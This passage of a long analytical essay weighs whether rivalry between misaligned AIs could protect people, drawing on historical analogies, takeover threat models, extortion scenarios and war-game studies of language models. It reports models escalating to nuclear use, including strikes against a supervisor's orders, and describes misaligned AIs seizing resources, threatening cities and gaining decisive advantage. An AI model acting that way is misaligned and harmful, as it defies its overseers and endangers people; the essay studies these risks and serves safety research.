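Redwood Research argues that people have a great advantage over a later AI because they already exist and can negotiate openly with the early one. They would lose much of that advantage if the two AIs existed at the same time, because the later one could then talk to the early one too, probably much faster than people could. So the proposal works best when the rival is a successor that nobody has built yet.

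### The danger of creating the next dominant AI

If people helped A defeat B, they might only replace one dominant AI with another. Suppose B has 50 units of computing power, A has 30 and people have 20. People lend A 15 units, and A wins without losing any units. Half of B's units survive. If A keeps the loan and takes the 25 surviving units, it has 70 and people have 5. If A keeps the loan but people take the surviving units, A has 45 and people have 30.

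Before the fight, people would therefore need to decide who gets the loser's computers and have some way to enforce that decision, because A would have little reason to hand them over once it had won. People would be safer if they controlled the power supply to those computers throughout, or if A provided only information and people shut B down themselves. Redwood Research's plan has this advantage, because the early AI can expose its rivals without getting control of any more machines.

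What people give A could also make it dangerous. Pan distinguishes offers by how freely an AI could use them and how much lasting influence they would give it. An AI with modest aims might accept a donation to a cause it likes or a chance to work on its favourite tasks. An ambitious AI would probably want something that gave it more power, such as computing time it could use without supervision.

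People would also have to decide whether they prefer A to B. Pan gives the example of an early AI that wants to be a sadistic dictator over digital minds. People might reasonably refuse to help it, even if refusing left them at greater risk of takeover by a later AI. She guesses that early AIs would tend to have more human-like values than later ones, but doubts that people could be confident enough about the values of either to base a decision on the difference.

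People might not agree on which AI to support. The company that built A could lend it more computers to stop B from winning, while B's developer did the same for B. Each company would have a reason to keep lending as long as the other did, so their rivalry would make both AIs stronger.

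## What animals and weaker peoples gained from the wars of the strong

Nobody has seen a war between AIs, so people who argue about one often rely on analogies. The reader who raised the question with Karnofsky pointed to animals living through human wars, and others point to peoples who lived between rival colonial empires. Ecologists and historians know a fair amount about what happened to both.

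### Wildlife in African wars

Before 2018, ecologists had found cases in which war helped wild animals and cases in which it harmed them, but nobody had measured the overall effect. That year Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle published a study of large plant-eating mammals in Africa's protected areas between 1946 and 2010. According to Princeton University's *The ecological costs of war in Africa* (2018), Daskin searched nearly 500 sources for estimates of a species' numbers in the same area in at least two years, and calculated how fast the population had grown or shrunk in between. He then used conflict databases to find out how often there had been fighting in that area. The study covered 253 population trends for 36 species, from antelopes to elephants, in 126 protected areas across 19 countries.

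Animal populations were stable in peacetime but shrank with as little as one year of conflict every two to five decades, and they almost always shrank where conflict was most frequent. The frequency of conflict predicted the trends better than anything else Daskin and Pringle tested, including drought, mining and corruption. The number of people killed in the fighting made no detectable difference.

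This last finding suggests that weapons fired in battle weren't the main problem. Daskin thinks war mostly harms wildlife by weakening the institutions that protect it, while soldiers and hungry civilians hunt for meat and ivory. The study can't prove this, because it only compares places that had more war with places that had less.

The study grew out of a visit to Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique, where a war of independence and then a civil war from 1977 to 1992 wiped out more than 90 percent of the wildlife. Hunting continued for years after the fighting ended. By the early 2000s, aerial counts found fewer than 100 each of buffalo, hippos, wildebeest and zebra. None of these populations disappeared, and by 2018 the park's wildlife had recovered to 80 percent of its pre-war abundance.

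Gorongosa shows that a badly damaged population can recover, but the government, a charity and the park's staff helped the animals by suppressing illegal hunting and creating jobs for people in nearby villages. People who survived a war between misaligned AIs would need the winner to leave them enough room to recover, which it might have no reason to do.

Daskin and Pringle (2022), in *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife*, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that war generally increases both hunting and habitat destruction. One analysis they cite found that tropical forests disappeared two to four times as fast in conflict areas as in peaceful ones, although it didn't control for differences in population density. Fighters sometimes killed animals for political reasons too. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, militia-controlled charcoal producers killed mountain gorillas to try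 to destabilise Virunga National Park.

### Refuges created by war

War can also keep people away from animals. Elephants multiplied during Zimbabwe's war in the 1970s, allegedly because the bush was too dangerous even for ivory poachers. *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa* notes that scattered landmines can turn an area into a refuge by discouraging hunters and settlers, though war also makes automatic weapons much easier to get.

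The best-known refuge is the Korean Demilitarized Zone, a strip 4 kilometres wide and 248 kilometres long that has separated the two Koreas since the 1953 armistice. White-naped cranes, Asiatic black bears and Amur gorals, which are wild relatives of the goat, live there. *Proposal of a Non-Invasive Research Approach Based on a Comparative Analysis* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the zone and the restricted land beside it make up 1.13 percent of South Korea's area but contain about 4,315 species, or 16.5 percent of those known in the country. Any varied piece of countryside will contain many common species, so the rare animals are better evidence than the species count that the zone has helped.

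Korean wildlife gained this refuge from a long stand-off, not from the fighting before it. An ecologist who counts birds there said in an interview carried by the radio station KCRW that people had preserved the area because entering it could get them killed, not because they felt a duty to nature.

After more than 70 years, the refuge is under pressure from both sides. South Korea plans to move the Civilian Control Line, which restricts access to land south of the zone, north by an average of 2 kilometres. This will ease limits on land use across about 270 square kilometres (Kang 2026, *Narrower Civilian Control Line to help develop surrounding areas*). The defence ministry will also lift restrictions on another 450 square kilometres of military protection zones, and it had already moved parts of the line closer to the border at the request of local governments (Bahk 2026, *Defense ministry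 to redraw Civilian Control Line near inter-Korean border*).

North Korean soldiers have been clearing land, laying mines and building roads and fences along the border since 2024. By August 2026 they had finished about 90 percent of the clearing, as Bahk (2026) reports in *North Korea's border fortification raises questions over DMZ buffer role*. So the animals could lose habitat in the south because people want to use the land, and in the north because an army wants to fortify it.

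Peace brought new dangers to Colombia's forests. The conflict had reduced forest cover overall, but in some places militias had required farmers to leave up to 30 percent of the forest standing to hide fighters and coca crops. After the government and the rebels signed a peace accord, people moved into forests that the rebels had controlled. Daskin and Pringle report that fires in formerly rebel-held protected areas rose by 600 percent from 2017 to 2018.

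Fish in the North Sea gained more clearly from the Second World War than almost any other animals have from a war. Mines and attacks made much of the sea too dangerous for fishing, and navies took over most of the larger boats. British steam trawlers spent 97 percent less time fishing in 1941 than in 1938. In *An unintended experiment in fisheries science*, Beare, Hölker and colleagues studied catches from scientific surveys off north-east Scotland between 1928 and 1958. By 1945 there were nearly twelve times as many ten-year-old haddock as in 1939, and the survey catch of cod had risen from 4 to 36 kilograms per hour. Changes in temperature and salinity didn't convincingly explain the increase. Once fishing resumed, the oldest haddock declined fastest.

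The gain didn't last long. Holm (2012), in *World War II and the “Great Acceleration” of North Atlantic Fisheries*, found that fishermen had used up most of the North Sea's wartime surplus within about ten years of the peace, and most of the surplus elsewhere in the North Atlantic by 1960. They had also become better at catching fish. Sonar, which navies had developed to find submarines, later helped them find shoals, and naval radio positioning systems helped them return to good fishing grounds.

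The war also contributed to the collapse of the North Sea herring stock in 1975. After the German market for fresh fish collapsed, Danish skippers had large catches of herring and nobody to sell them to, so they began turning the fish into meal for animal feed, an industry that could use almost unlimited quantities. Even during the war, fish didn't gain everywhere. Danish landings trebled to about 250,000 tonnes by 1944, and German trawlers moved to parts of the Baltic where nobody had trawled commercially before.

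Animals tended to gain where danger kept people out, and to lose where fighters or hungry civilians could eat or sell them. This complicates the idea that people would be safer if rival AIs needed them. An elephant can't withhold its tusks, and people who couldn't defend their power stations or farmland might be in much the same position.

### The Iroquois between Britain and France

Weaker peoples could at least negotiate. The Iroquois, a league of five and later six nations in what is now upstate New York, lived between French Canada and the English colonies and controlled important routes from the Hudson River to the Great Lakes. Both empires wanted the furs that came along those routes. In wartime, each also wanted Iroquois warriors as allies, or at least neutral.

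The Iroquois learned in the 1690s how costly it could be to rely on one empire. They fought France as England's allies, but England made peace in 1697 and left them to carry on alone. According to an English count, they had about half as many fighting men in 1698 as in 1689. (Some had moved to Canada.)

In 1701 the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) promised the French in Montreal to stay neutral in future wars between France and England. At about the same time, they gave the English king their claim to western hunting lands, hoping he would protect their access. For most of the next half-century, both empires courted them with presents and trade. Their neutrality was never complete, since some Mohawks fought for Britain in the 1740s, but neither empire conquered them.

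The balance lasted nearly 60 years and ended because Britain won. In 1759, with France losing, Iroquois warriors helped the British capture Fort Niagara. Montreal surrendered the next year, and France formally gave up Canada in 1763. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut back on presents and gunpowder, since he no longer had to compete with the French. Many Senecas, who belonged to the Iroquois league, joined other peoples in an uprising against the British that year. Britain then resumed some of the presents and banned settlement west of the Appalachians, but settlers kept coming.

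A new rivalry between Britain and its American colonies didn't restore the old balance. Most people in four of the six Iroquois nations sided with Britain, and American troops destroyed about 40 of their towns in 1779. Britain's 1783 peace treaty didn't mention its Iroquois allies. Most of the Oneida sided with the Americans, who won, but in 1788 New York State acquired all but about 300,000 of the Oneida's roughly 6 million acres. Whichever side they had fought on, the Iroquois couldn't make their former allies stay loyal to them.

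### Siam between Britain and France

Siam, now Thailand, did much better. In the second half of the nineteenth century, Britain was taking over Burma and the Malay states, while France was taking over Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos. Siam lay between them. It could offer both empires trade, and its government kept order in a large territory, so neither empire had to pay to rule it. While Siam stayed independent, it also kept their armies apart along much of what would otherwise have been a shared border.

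Siam made large concessions to stay independent. In 1855 King Mongkut signed a treaty with Britain that limited import duties to 3 percent and exempted British subjects from Siamese courts. Other countries soon obtained similar terms. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok. The Siamese hoped for British support, but Britain advised them to accept France's demands, and they lost the land east of the Mekong.

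Three years later, Britain and France agreed not to send troops into Siam's central river basin without each other's consent. Siam took no part in this agreement, which protected the centre of the country but left the outer provinces exposed. It ceded more land to France in 1904 and 1907, and transferred its claims over four Malay states to Britain in 1909.

Britain and France settled most of their colonial disputes in 1904, but neither went on to annex Siam. Both still found it useful to have an independent country between their colonies. Siam's kings had also spent decades building a central administration, a modern army and railways, which made the country harder to take over. By the late 1930s Siam had regained full control of its courts and tariffs.

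The balance lasted more than 80 years from the treaty of 1855, until Japan undermined the position of both European empires in the region. Japanese troops invaded Thailand in December 1941, and its government stopped resisting within a day.

The Iroquois were useful to Britain and France mainly because the two empires might fight in North America, so the Iroquois lost much of their influence when France left. Siam was useful because Britain and France wanted to avoid a fight, and they still did after they became friends. People might therefore be safer if rival AIs needed them to help keep the peace than if the AIs needed them only to win a war.

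### China and several rival powers

China had more to offer than either. Foreign merchants wanted its tea and silk and hoped to sell goods to its roughly 400 million people. Later, foreign governments also wanted ports, mines and railways there. Chinese officials had long tried to use some foreigners to control others, but their successes rarely lasted.

Britain fought the First Opium War alone from 1839 to 1842. The United States and France then got their own treaties with China. Under the treaties, each power could claim any privilege that China later gave another, even under force, so China could no longer reward one power and exclude the rest. Britain and France fought China together in the Second Opium War, from 1856 to 1860, and Russia used the crisis to acquire a large territory in the north-east.

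China's clearest success came in 1895, after it had lost a war with Japan and given up the Liaodong Peninsula in southern Manchuria. Russia, Germany and France didn't want Japan to have the peninsula and made Japan return it. In 1898 Russia forced China to lease the peninsula's southern tip to Russia. Germany, Britain and France also took leases along the coast.

In 1900 the Boxers, a movement hostile to foreigners and Chinese Christians, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing with the support of the imperial court. Eight countries sent troops, including Russia and Japan, which went to war with each other less than four years later. The eight powers took the city and made China agree to pay 450 million taels, or about 17,000 tonnes of silver, over 39 years.

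Even then, the powers didn't divide all of China into colonies. Each worried about what its rivals would get, and a country of that size would have been costly to govern. Their rivalry probably helped China survive as a state, but it didn't keep foreign armies out. In 1904 and 1905, Russia and Japan fought largely in Manchuria while China remained neutral.

The balance lasted from the 1840s until the First World War, though China suffered many losses during that time. European governments were then too busy fighting each other to restrain Japan, which seized Germany's Chinese port in 1914 and demanded wide powers over China the next year. Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and began a full-scale invasion in 1937. People who relied on several AIs to restrain one another could similarly lose that protection if two of them became too busy fighting elsewhere to restrain a third.

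### What colonial history says about playing rivals off

Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected about ten minds to decide almost everything, thinks this history should worry anyone who hopes to benefit from rivalry between AIs. He points out that Europeans fought each other constantly but still divided much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully, and he gives the Opium Wars and the Boxer Uprising as examples. He also imagines a Native American prophet who advises his tribe to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on Europe's balance of power. Kokotajlo thinks this advice would have been disastrously wrong.

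Thane Ruthenis argues that the strong cut out the weak because the strong can negotiate with each other faster. In Ruthenis's hypothetical example, a tribe tries to play two industrial nations against each other, but the nations negotiate with each other and cut the tribe out.

A commenter under Ruthenis's post objected that colonisation didn't usually go this way. Rival colonisers competed fiercely and rarely cooperated, and local peoples sided with one or another. The commenter thought the choice of ally probably mattered, and noted that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples had benefited from the rivalry, especially by trying to play both sides. The commenter replied that they generally hadn't, but their outcomes varied greatly.

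The two therefore disagree less than they first seem to. The Cherokee are also a weak example, because the United States forced most of them from their homeland in the 1830s and thousands died. They had been more numerous and lived farther from the early coastal colonies, so their allies may not explain why they fared better. The Mohegans fit the commenter's argument more closely. They helped the English defeat the Pequot in 1637 and remained influential in Connecticut for decades, although they later lost most of their land too.

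Kokotajlo's examples show that rivals can unite quickly against a weaker party that threatens something they all value, as they did against the Boxers. But the kings of Siam followed something close to his prophet's advice, and their country stayed independent. Events in China support Kokotajlo's view in 1860 and 1900, and the commenter's for a short time in 1895.

Three famous cases can't show how often such a strategy works. Daskin and Pringle compared 253 animal populations, but nobody has a similar count of peoples between rival empires. The three cases may also make the strategy look more promising than it usually was, because peoples who kept a balance for decades are likely to be better known than those who lost their independence before they could try.

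### Where the analogies fail

Animals can't bargain with an army by offering help, revealing where its enemy is hiding or threatening to cut off its electricity. The wildlife studies are therefore useful mainly for judging what would happen to people who had nothing to offer, or no way to withhold it. They may underestimate what people could gain by making deals. They may also underestimate the danger to people, since armies seldom see animals as a threat, whereas an AI might attack people to stop them from helping its rival or building another AI.

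Colonised peoples belonged to the same species as their colonisers and could join the same economy, unlike people facing misaligned AIs. An empire could profit from people who paid taxes, worked on its plantations or bought its cloth, so it often had a reason to keep them alive. Some people in the colonising countries also objected to how their governments treated colonised peoples. An AI with capable robots might need neither workers nor customers, and there might be no one on its side to object to how it treated people.

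The colonisers' advantages were also easier to acquire than an advanced AI's would be. The Iroquois could buy muskets, and Siam could hire foreign advisers and build railways, but people couldn't learn to think as fast as an advanced AI. They might be able to keep up by using other AIs, but they would have to trust them. Colonised peoples were worse off in another respect, because European diseases killed enormous numbers of Native Americans, and neither side could have prevented this by negotiating better.

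People also build the AIs they would face, which gives them far more influence than any colonised people had over an approaching empire. The Iroquois had no say in how many empires reached North America, what those empires wanted or how strong they were when they arrived. Developers can choose whether to build AIs at all and how many to train. They can also try to give them different goals, test them before release and decide which machines they run on. But most of this influence comes before the AIs are powerful enough to fight a war.

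## Why a war between AIs could harm people whoever won

The reader who raised the question with Karnofsky thought a war between powerful AIs would be bad for people whoever won. Several harms could make that true. Some would hurt people during the fighting, whichever side was ahead, while others depend on who wins and on the winner's goals.

### Damage to what people live on

AIs and people both need electricity, data networks and factories. Suppose one AI, A, wants to shut down the data centre that runs its rival, B, but can't break into the computers there. A could cut off power to the whole district, but it would have to keep the power off until the data centre's backup generators ran out of fuel, a day or two later. By then, food would be spoiling, water pumps would have stopped and hospitals would be using up their own fuel. A might do this without wanting to hurt anyone, if it cared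 more about beating B than about avoiding the harm.

This harm requires AIs and people to share infrastructure, which is very likely for early AIs. Later ones might have their own power stations, far from any city. The attacker must also prefer destroying a power station to capturing it. An AI that expects to win would rather keep it, so the losing side may be more dangerous to people.

A purely digital war might do much less damage. An essayist using the name A. Nobody describes a scenario in which one AI secretly studies a rival, then wipes out all its copies and backups within seconds. Researchers would see an advanced system fail for no apparent reason. Destroying an AI might take only a break-in and attacks on a few buildings, whereas killing everyone would take weapons on every continent. The essayist is speculating, and concedes that an AI with hidden copies would be hard to erase.

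Digital attacks can also spread beyond their targets. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. It reached companies around the world, crippled the Danish shipping firm Maersk and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. A digital war between AIs would spare people only if the AIs could target their attacks more precisely than those hackers did and had a reason to do so.

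### Weapons that machines survive better

Two AIs could fight a war that killed billions of people but left both AIs running. An engineered virus can kill people without damaging computers, and radioactive fallout can ruin the farmland that people, unlike AIs, depend on for food.

It is less clear why they would choose such weapons. A biological virus can't damage B's computers, so it helps A win only if B needs people, for example to repair its servers. But if B still needs people, A probably does too, and would have to protect its own workers from the disease. Once robots had replaced the workers on both sides, killing people would no longer weaken either AI. A might still kill people to stop them from building another rival.

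Nuclear weapons are a more straightforward danger because they destroy data centres as well as cities. An AI with copies in a remote bunker might accept a nuclear war that no sane government would. But it would need working computers and power afterwards, and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere can damage electronics over a wide area.

A purely digital war would involve neither kind of weapon, but an AI that was losing such a war might use them. The war would therefore stay digital only if the losing side preferred defeat to escalation or had no access to these weapons.

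### Taking what people have

An AI that never attacked people could still take their electricity, land and labour. In peacetime, it might leave them a share because seizing it wasn't worth the trouble. In a war, it would have much more to lose by leaving them that share.

Suppose AI systems A and B can each field 100 equally good units, but A gives up 5 so that people have enough power for their homes and farms, while B gives up none. In Lanchester's model of aimed fire, that difference is enough for B to destroy all of A's units and have about 31 of its own left. B can then take people's share of the power as well.

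The AIs might also force people to work, as governments conscript soldiers. The AIs would have a reason to keep useful workers alive, but people without useful skills would be in more danger, because they would consume food and power that either side could use elsewhere.

These losses would occur during a war only if it lasted long enough for extra resources to matter. If the fighting lasted seconds, the AIs would have no time to conscript engineers or seize farms. But AIs that expected such a short war would want to be as strong as possible when it began, so they might take people's resources in the years before it.

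### Threats against people

If A cares about people, B can put pressure on A by threatening them. Suppose B demands computers worth 10 to it and commits itself to destroying a city if A refuses. Destroying the city would leave B worse off by 2. If A gives in with probability p, the threat is worth 10p − 2(1 − p) to B, which is positive whenever p is above 1/6. B would therefore gain on average from such threats even if A refused four times out of five and B destroyed a city after each refusal. If A didn't care about people, B would have no reason to make the threat.

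The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent AI from causing vast suffering, counts such threats among the worst results of failed cooperation. In a 2021 overview of its work, it warns that if one AI has committed to carrying out its threats and the other to never giving in, the threatened harm happens even though neither gains from it.

Greater intelligence may not prevent such conflicts, since each AI would still have reasons to hide what it would really do. The overview acknowledges, though, that some very smart people disagree about how likely these conflicts are. Training could also make an AI spiteful, for instance if it had benefited from punishing others. Such an AI might hurt people under A's protection even if it had nothing to gain.

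The threatened outcomes could be worse than death. Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that an AI with a complete description of what people value would also have one of what they most want to avoid. If other AIs could extort concessions from it, that description would identify the most effective threat. He therefore thought early AIs should carry out limited tasks without a full description of human values. That would make them less useful to a blackmailer, but also less able to defend people's interests. A commenter doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they dislike, since both come from comparing one outcome with another.

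Another proposal is to give B something harmless to threaten. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Suppose an owner makes their AI care as much about a rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 to hurt the owner. The rival can then threaten to burn its own money instead and is just as likely to get its way. If it carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing.

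Researchers tested this on language models with 101 scenarios, each containing an ordinary threat and an equally costly harmless one. The models were meant to respond to both in the same way. Simply telling a model to adopt the extra goal worked much less well than training it further. A three-step procedure worked about as well as training and had the fewest side effects. The model identified the harmless threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and then responded to the translation without seeing the original.

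This could protect people only if B believed that A cared about the money. If B had doubts, it would threaten the city instead. Yudkowsky also warned that an AI with a simple decoy goal might realise that nobody would bring about the decoy event if it didn't object to it, and so leave that goal out when designing its successor. And a surrogate goal wouldn't protect people whom B harms for military reasons.

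Keeping a war digital would help people only a little here, because B could still threaten to shut down hospitals. B could also make such threats without a war, so people might suffer from them during an armed peace.

### A winner with no rival

If one AI wins outright, people lose whatever protection the rivalry gave them, because no second AI is left to compete for their help or to stop the winner from harming them. According to A. Nobody, the winner would then kill everyone, because people could always build a new rival. That is a plausible motive, but the winner might prevent a new rival simply by controlling the chip factories and large computers.

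This harm depends on a decisive victory by an AI that doesn't care about people. An aligned AI's victory could save them. But an aligned AI would probably start at a disadvantage, because it would spend part of its strength on protecting people and its enemies could threaten those people. An AI could also end up with no rivals without a war, by outgrowing the others.

A quick digital war would spare cities but leave the winner with nearly all its strength. People would benefit most from a war that destroyed the AIs and spared everything else, but they have no obvious way to bring one about.

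### Several AIs or one

A world of several AIs that might fight could still be better than a world ruled by one. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein compare the two with a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If a single superintelligence defeats all the others, it has a 10 percent chance of being on people's side. If a large population of superintelligences survives, about 10 percent of them will be.

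Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be more likely to survive in the second case. Enough of the AIs might be aligned to protect people, even if most weren't. People might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

How much people gain from having several AIs depends on how many aligned ones they need. Suppose there are five AIs and each independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is 41 percent, but the chance that at least two are is only 8 percent, and the chance that at least three are is below 1 percent. If one aligned AI could protect people, having five AIs would be much better than having one, but if it took two, people would do slightly better with a single AI that had a 10 percent chance of being aligned.

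Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that several AIs bring a danger of their own. If the AIs fought a long war that nobody could win, humanity might become a "civilian casualty", even if many of them were aligned. A high enough risk of lasting conflict could therefore make it safer to gamble once on a single AI. They still judge several AIs to be safer on balance, but they don't estimate how likely such a conflict is. (Most of their paper concerns which outcome to expect, given how quickly AIs could attack or defend themselves.)

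In the thought experiment, each AI's chance of being aligned is also independent of the others', but AIs trained in similar ways may fail in similar ways. If five developers use such similar data and methods that they would all make the same mistakes, either all five AIs are aligned or none are. The chance of having at least one aligned AI is then 10 percent, the same as with one AI. If the five outcomes are equally likely to be linked in this way or fully independent, the chance is about 25 percent.

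Similar training could therefore remove most of the advantage of having several AIs but leave the danger of war, since five AIs that each want power for themselves can still fight over it. Developers who want several AIs as insurance would have to train them in ways that make them unlikely to go wrong together.

### How likely war would have to be

Suppose people have a 10 percent chance of surviving under one AI, 50 percent under several AIs at peace and 5 percent under several at war. These numbers are invented for illustration. If w is the probability of war, people's chance of surviving under several AIs is 50(1 − w) + 5w percent. This equals 10 percent when w is 40/45, so people are more likely to survive under several AIs than under one unless the probability of war is above about 89 percent.

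The table keeps the chance under one AI at 10 percent and varies the other two.

| Survival with several AIs at peace | Survival with several AIs at war | Several AIs are better if the chance of war is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 89% |
| 50% | 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 12% | 5% | 29% |

Even if nobody could survive a war, the threshold in the first case would fall only from 89 to 80 percent. It would fall much further if people would do badly in peacetime too. Two people who disagree about whether several AIs are safer than one may therefore disagree mostly about how people would fare in peacetime. If the AIs were all misaligned in the same way, or divided the world among themselves, peace between them might be hardly better for people than rule by a single AI.

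The chance of war also depends on how long the AIs coexist. If it were 2 percent a year, the chance of a war having happened would be about two-thirds after 54 years and 89 percent after 109. People would take the risk only once with a single AI but repeatedly with several, although they would at least have lived through the peaceful years and might have used them to make war less likely.

In the first row, a war would cut people's chance of survival from 50 percent to 5 percent. Someone who favours having several AIs because of such numbers should therefore be especially keen to keep them at peace.

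### Language models in war games

Nobody can measure the chance of war between AIs with goals of their own, or how far such AIs would go to spare people, but researchers have made language models play the leaders of rival states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

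The two players led fictional nuclear powers in a crisis, such as a dispute over mineral deposits. On each turn, both assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, and both acted at the same time.

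At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of force only about a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the game's random accidents turned a smaller attack or a final warning by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

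GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually after showing restraint. When the game had a fixed end, it won six out of eight and became far more willing to use nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 tried to confine its strikes to military targets, whereas Gemini threatened the other side's population centres.

These results depend heavily on the rules. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model that made concessions would usually have lost. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. The rules counted territory and military losses but not civilian deaths.

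The closest these games come to showing that AIs from different companies fail in the same ways is that models from three companies all refused to concede. The rules of the games could explain this as well as similar training could. Similarity between the players also did not reliably prevent escalation. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons.

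Payne's study followed an earlier experiment with much weaker models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations for 14 turns. In each run, the same model controlled all eight. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, one of them peaceful, and ran each combination ten times.

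All five models escalated at first, and they built up their armies even though they could disarm and disarming brought benefits. Among the four models with safety training, nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2 percent of actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose them about 7 percent of the time. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and warned that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study with similar findings for 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

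*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found milder behavior. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about what a real state should do. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and no model recommended actual use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers. A single answer isn't comparable with a whole game, in which a player has many chances to escalate, but the gap suggests that the format of a test greatly affects its results.

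The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. Of the 28 pairs of models they compared, 27 differed significantly in crises, but none did on whether a state should try to acquire nuclear weapons. Models may therefore share some tendencies and not others, although the nuclear weapons set had only 25 scenarios instead of 76, which makes differences harder to detect.

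The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that couldn't retaliate. In one scenario, the nuclear power was certain to win without a strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched one anyway in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English, but in only 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. The prompt was in English both times and never mentioned civilians. Five of the other models launched in most runs, whatever the language.

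In all these experiments, the models act for states and take their goals from a prompt, so the results are better evidence about wars between governments that rely on AI than about wars between AIs. A model that loses such a game doesn't lose its computers or get deleted. An AI that risked either might be more careful about starting a war. It might also be more ruthless once the war had begun, because it would have no population of its own to protect.

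The games show that current models won't reliably hold back from mass killing when the set-up rewards it, but they provide almost no evidence of how much a misaligned AI would give up to keep bystanders alive. To study that, researchers could set two AIs with conflicting goals against each other, add a third party, and vary how much either AI would gain by harming it.

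## How long rivalry could delay domination by one system

Rivalry between AIs can give people time only until one AI is able to beat the rest. When that happens depends on how far ahead the leader is, how quickly it can attack and how quickly its rivals can protect themselves.

### What makes a lead decisive

A party with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, might not use it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggested that a government might hold back because it was unsure of its chances, had limited aims or couldn't rely on its own officials. He thinks these reasons would restrain an AI less.

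Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote Bostrom's example of how a modest lead could become decisive. An AI takes nine months to go from human-level ability to a crossover point, after which it drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to become vastly better than any human. If system A starts six months before system B, A finishes in month 12, but B doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. With these numbers, any lead longer than three months lets A finish before B reaches the crossover.

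Wu doubts that being first is enough to dominate, because it takes time to turn a discovery into power. Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody tested an atomic bomb until July 1945, and having one didn't give the United States control of the world. Rivals can also usually become strong enough to resist the leader before the leader becomes strong enough to dominate them. The leader might hit a bottleneck, which would let the others catch up. But the bomb is an imperfect example because the United States never tried to use its monopoly to take over the world, so nobody knows how close it could have come.

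Nuclear weapons may make a decisive lead harder to get. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which is about rivalry between states, even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed. Governments can cut their command systems off from outside networks so hackers can't disable them. The threat of a nuclear strike would make an open takeover dangerous for an AI, but it wouldn't stop an AI that gained control gradually without provoking a launch.

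### Whether gradual progress can produce a decisive lead

In Bostrom's example, AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, a rise known as takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate even if progress were slower and shared among many companies, though those conditions might be expected to keep the companies close together.

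He supposed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He estimated that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If a lead of about 30 years was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough at the faster pace. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that some project or AI would get such a lead.

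Gradual progress can also be very fast. In a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

Kokotajlo's critics replied that a project couldn't get ahead of everybody unless it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered that it could use everyone else's published ideas while keeping its own ideas secret. Spies might steal some of the project's ideas, but the Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

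He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose A has 100 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 new ideas a year, which puts them a year behind. If they start gaining 1,000 ideas a year and A still has only 100 secrets, they are about five weeks behind. To remain a year ahead, A would need ten times as many secrets.

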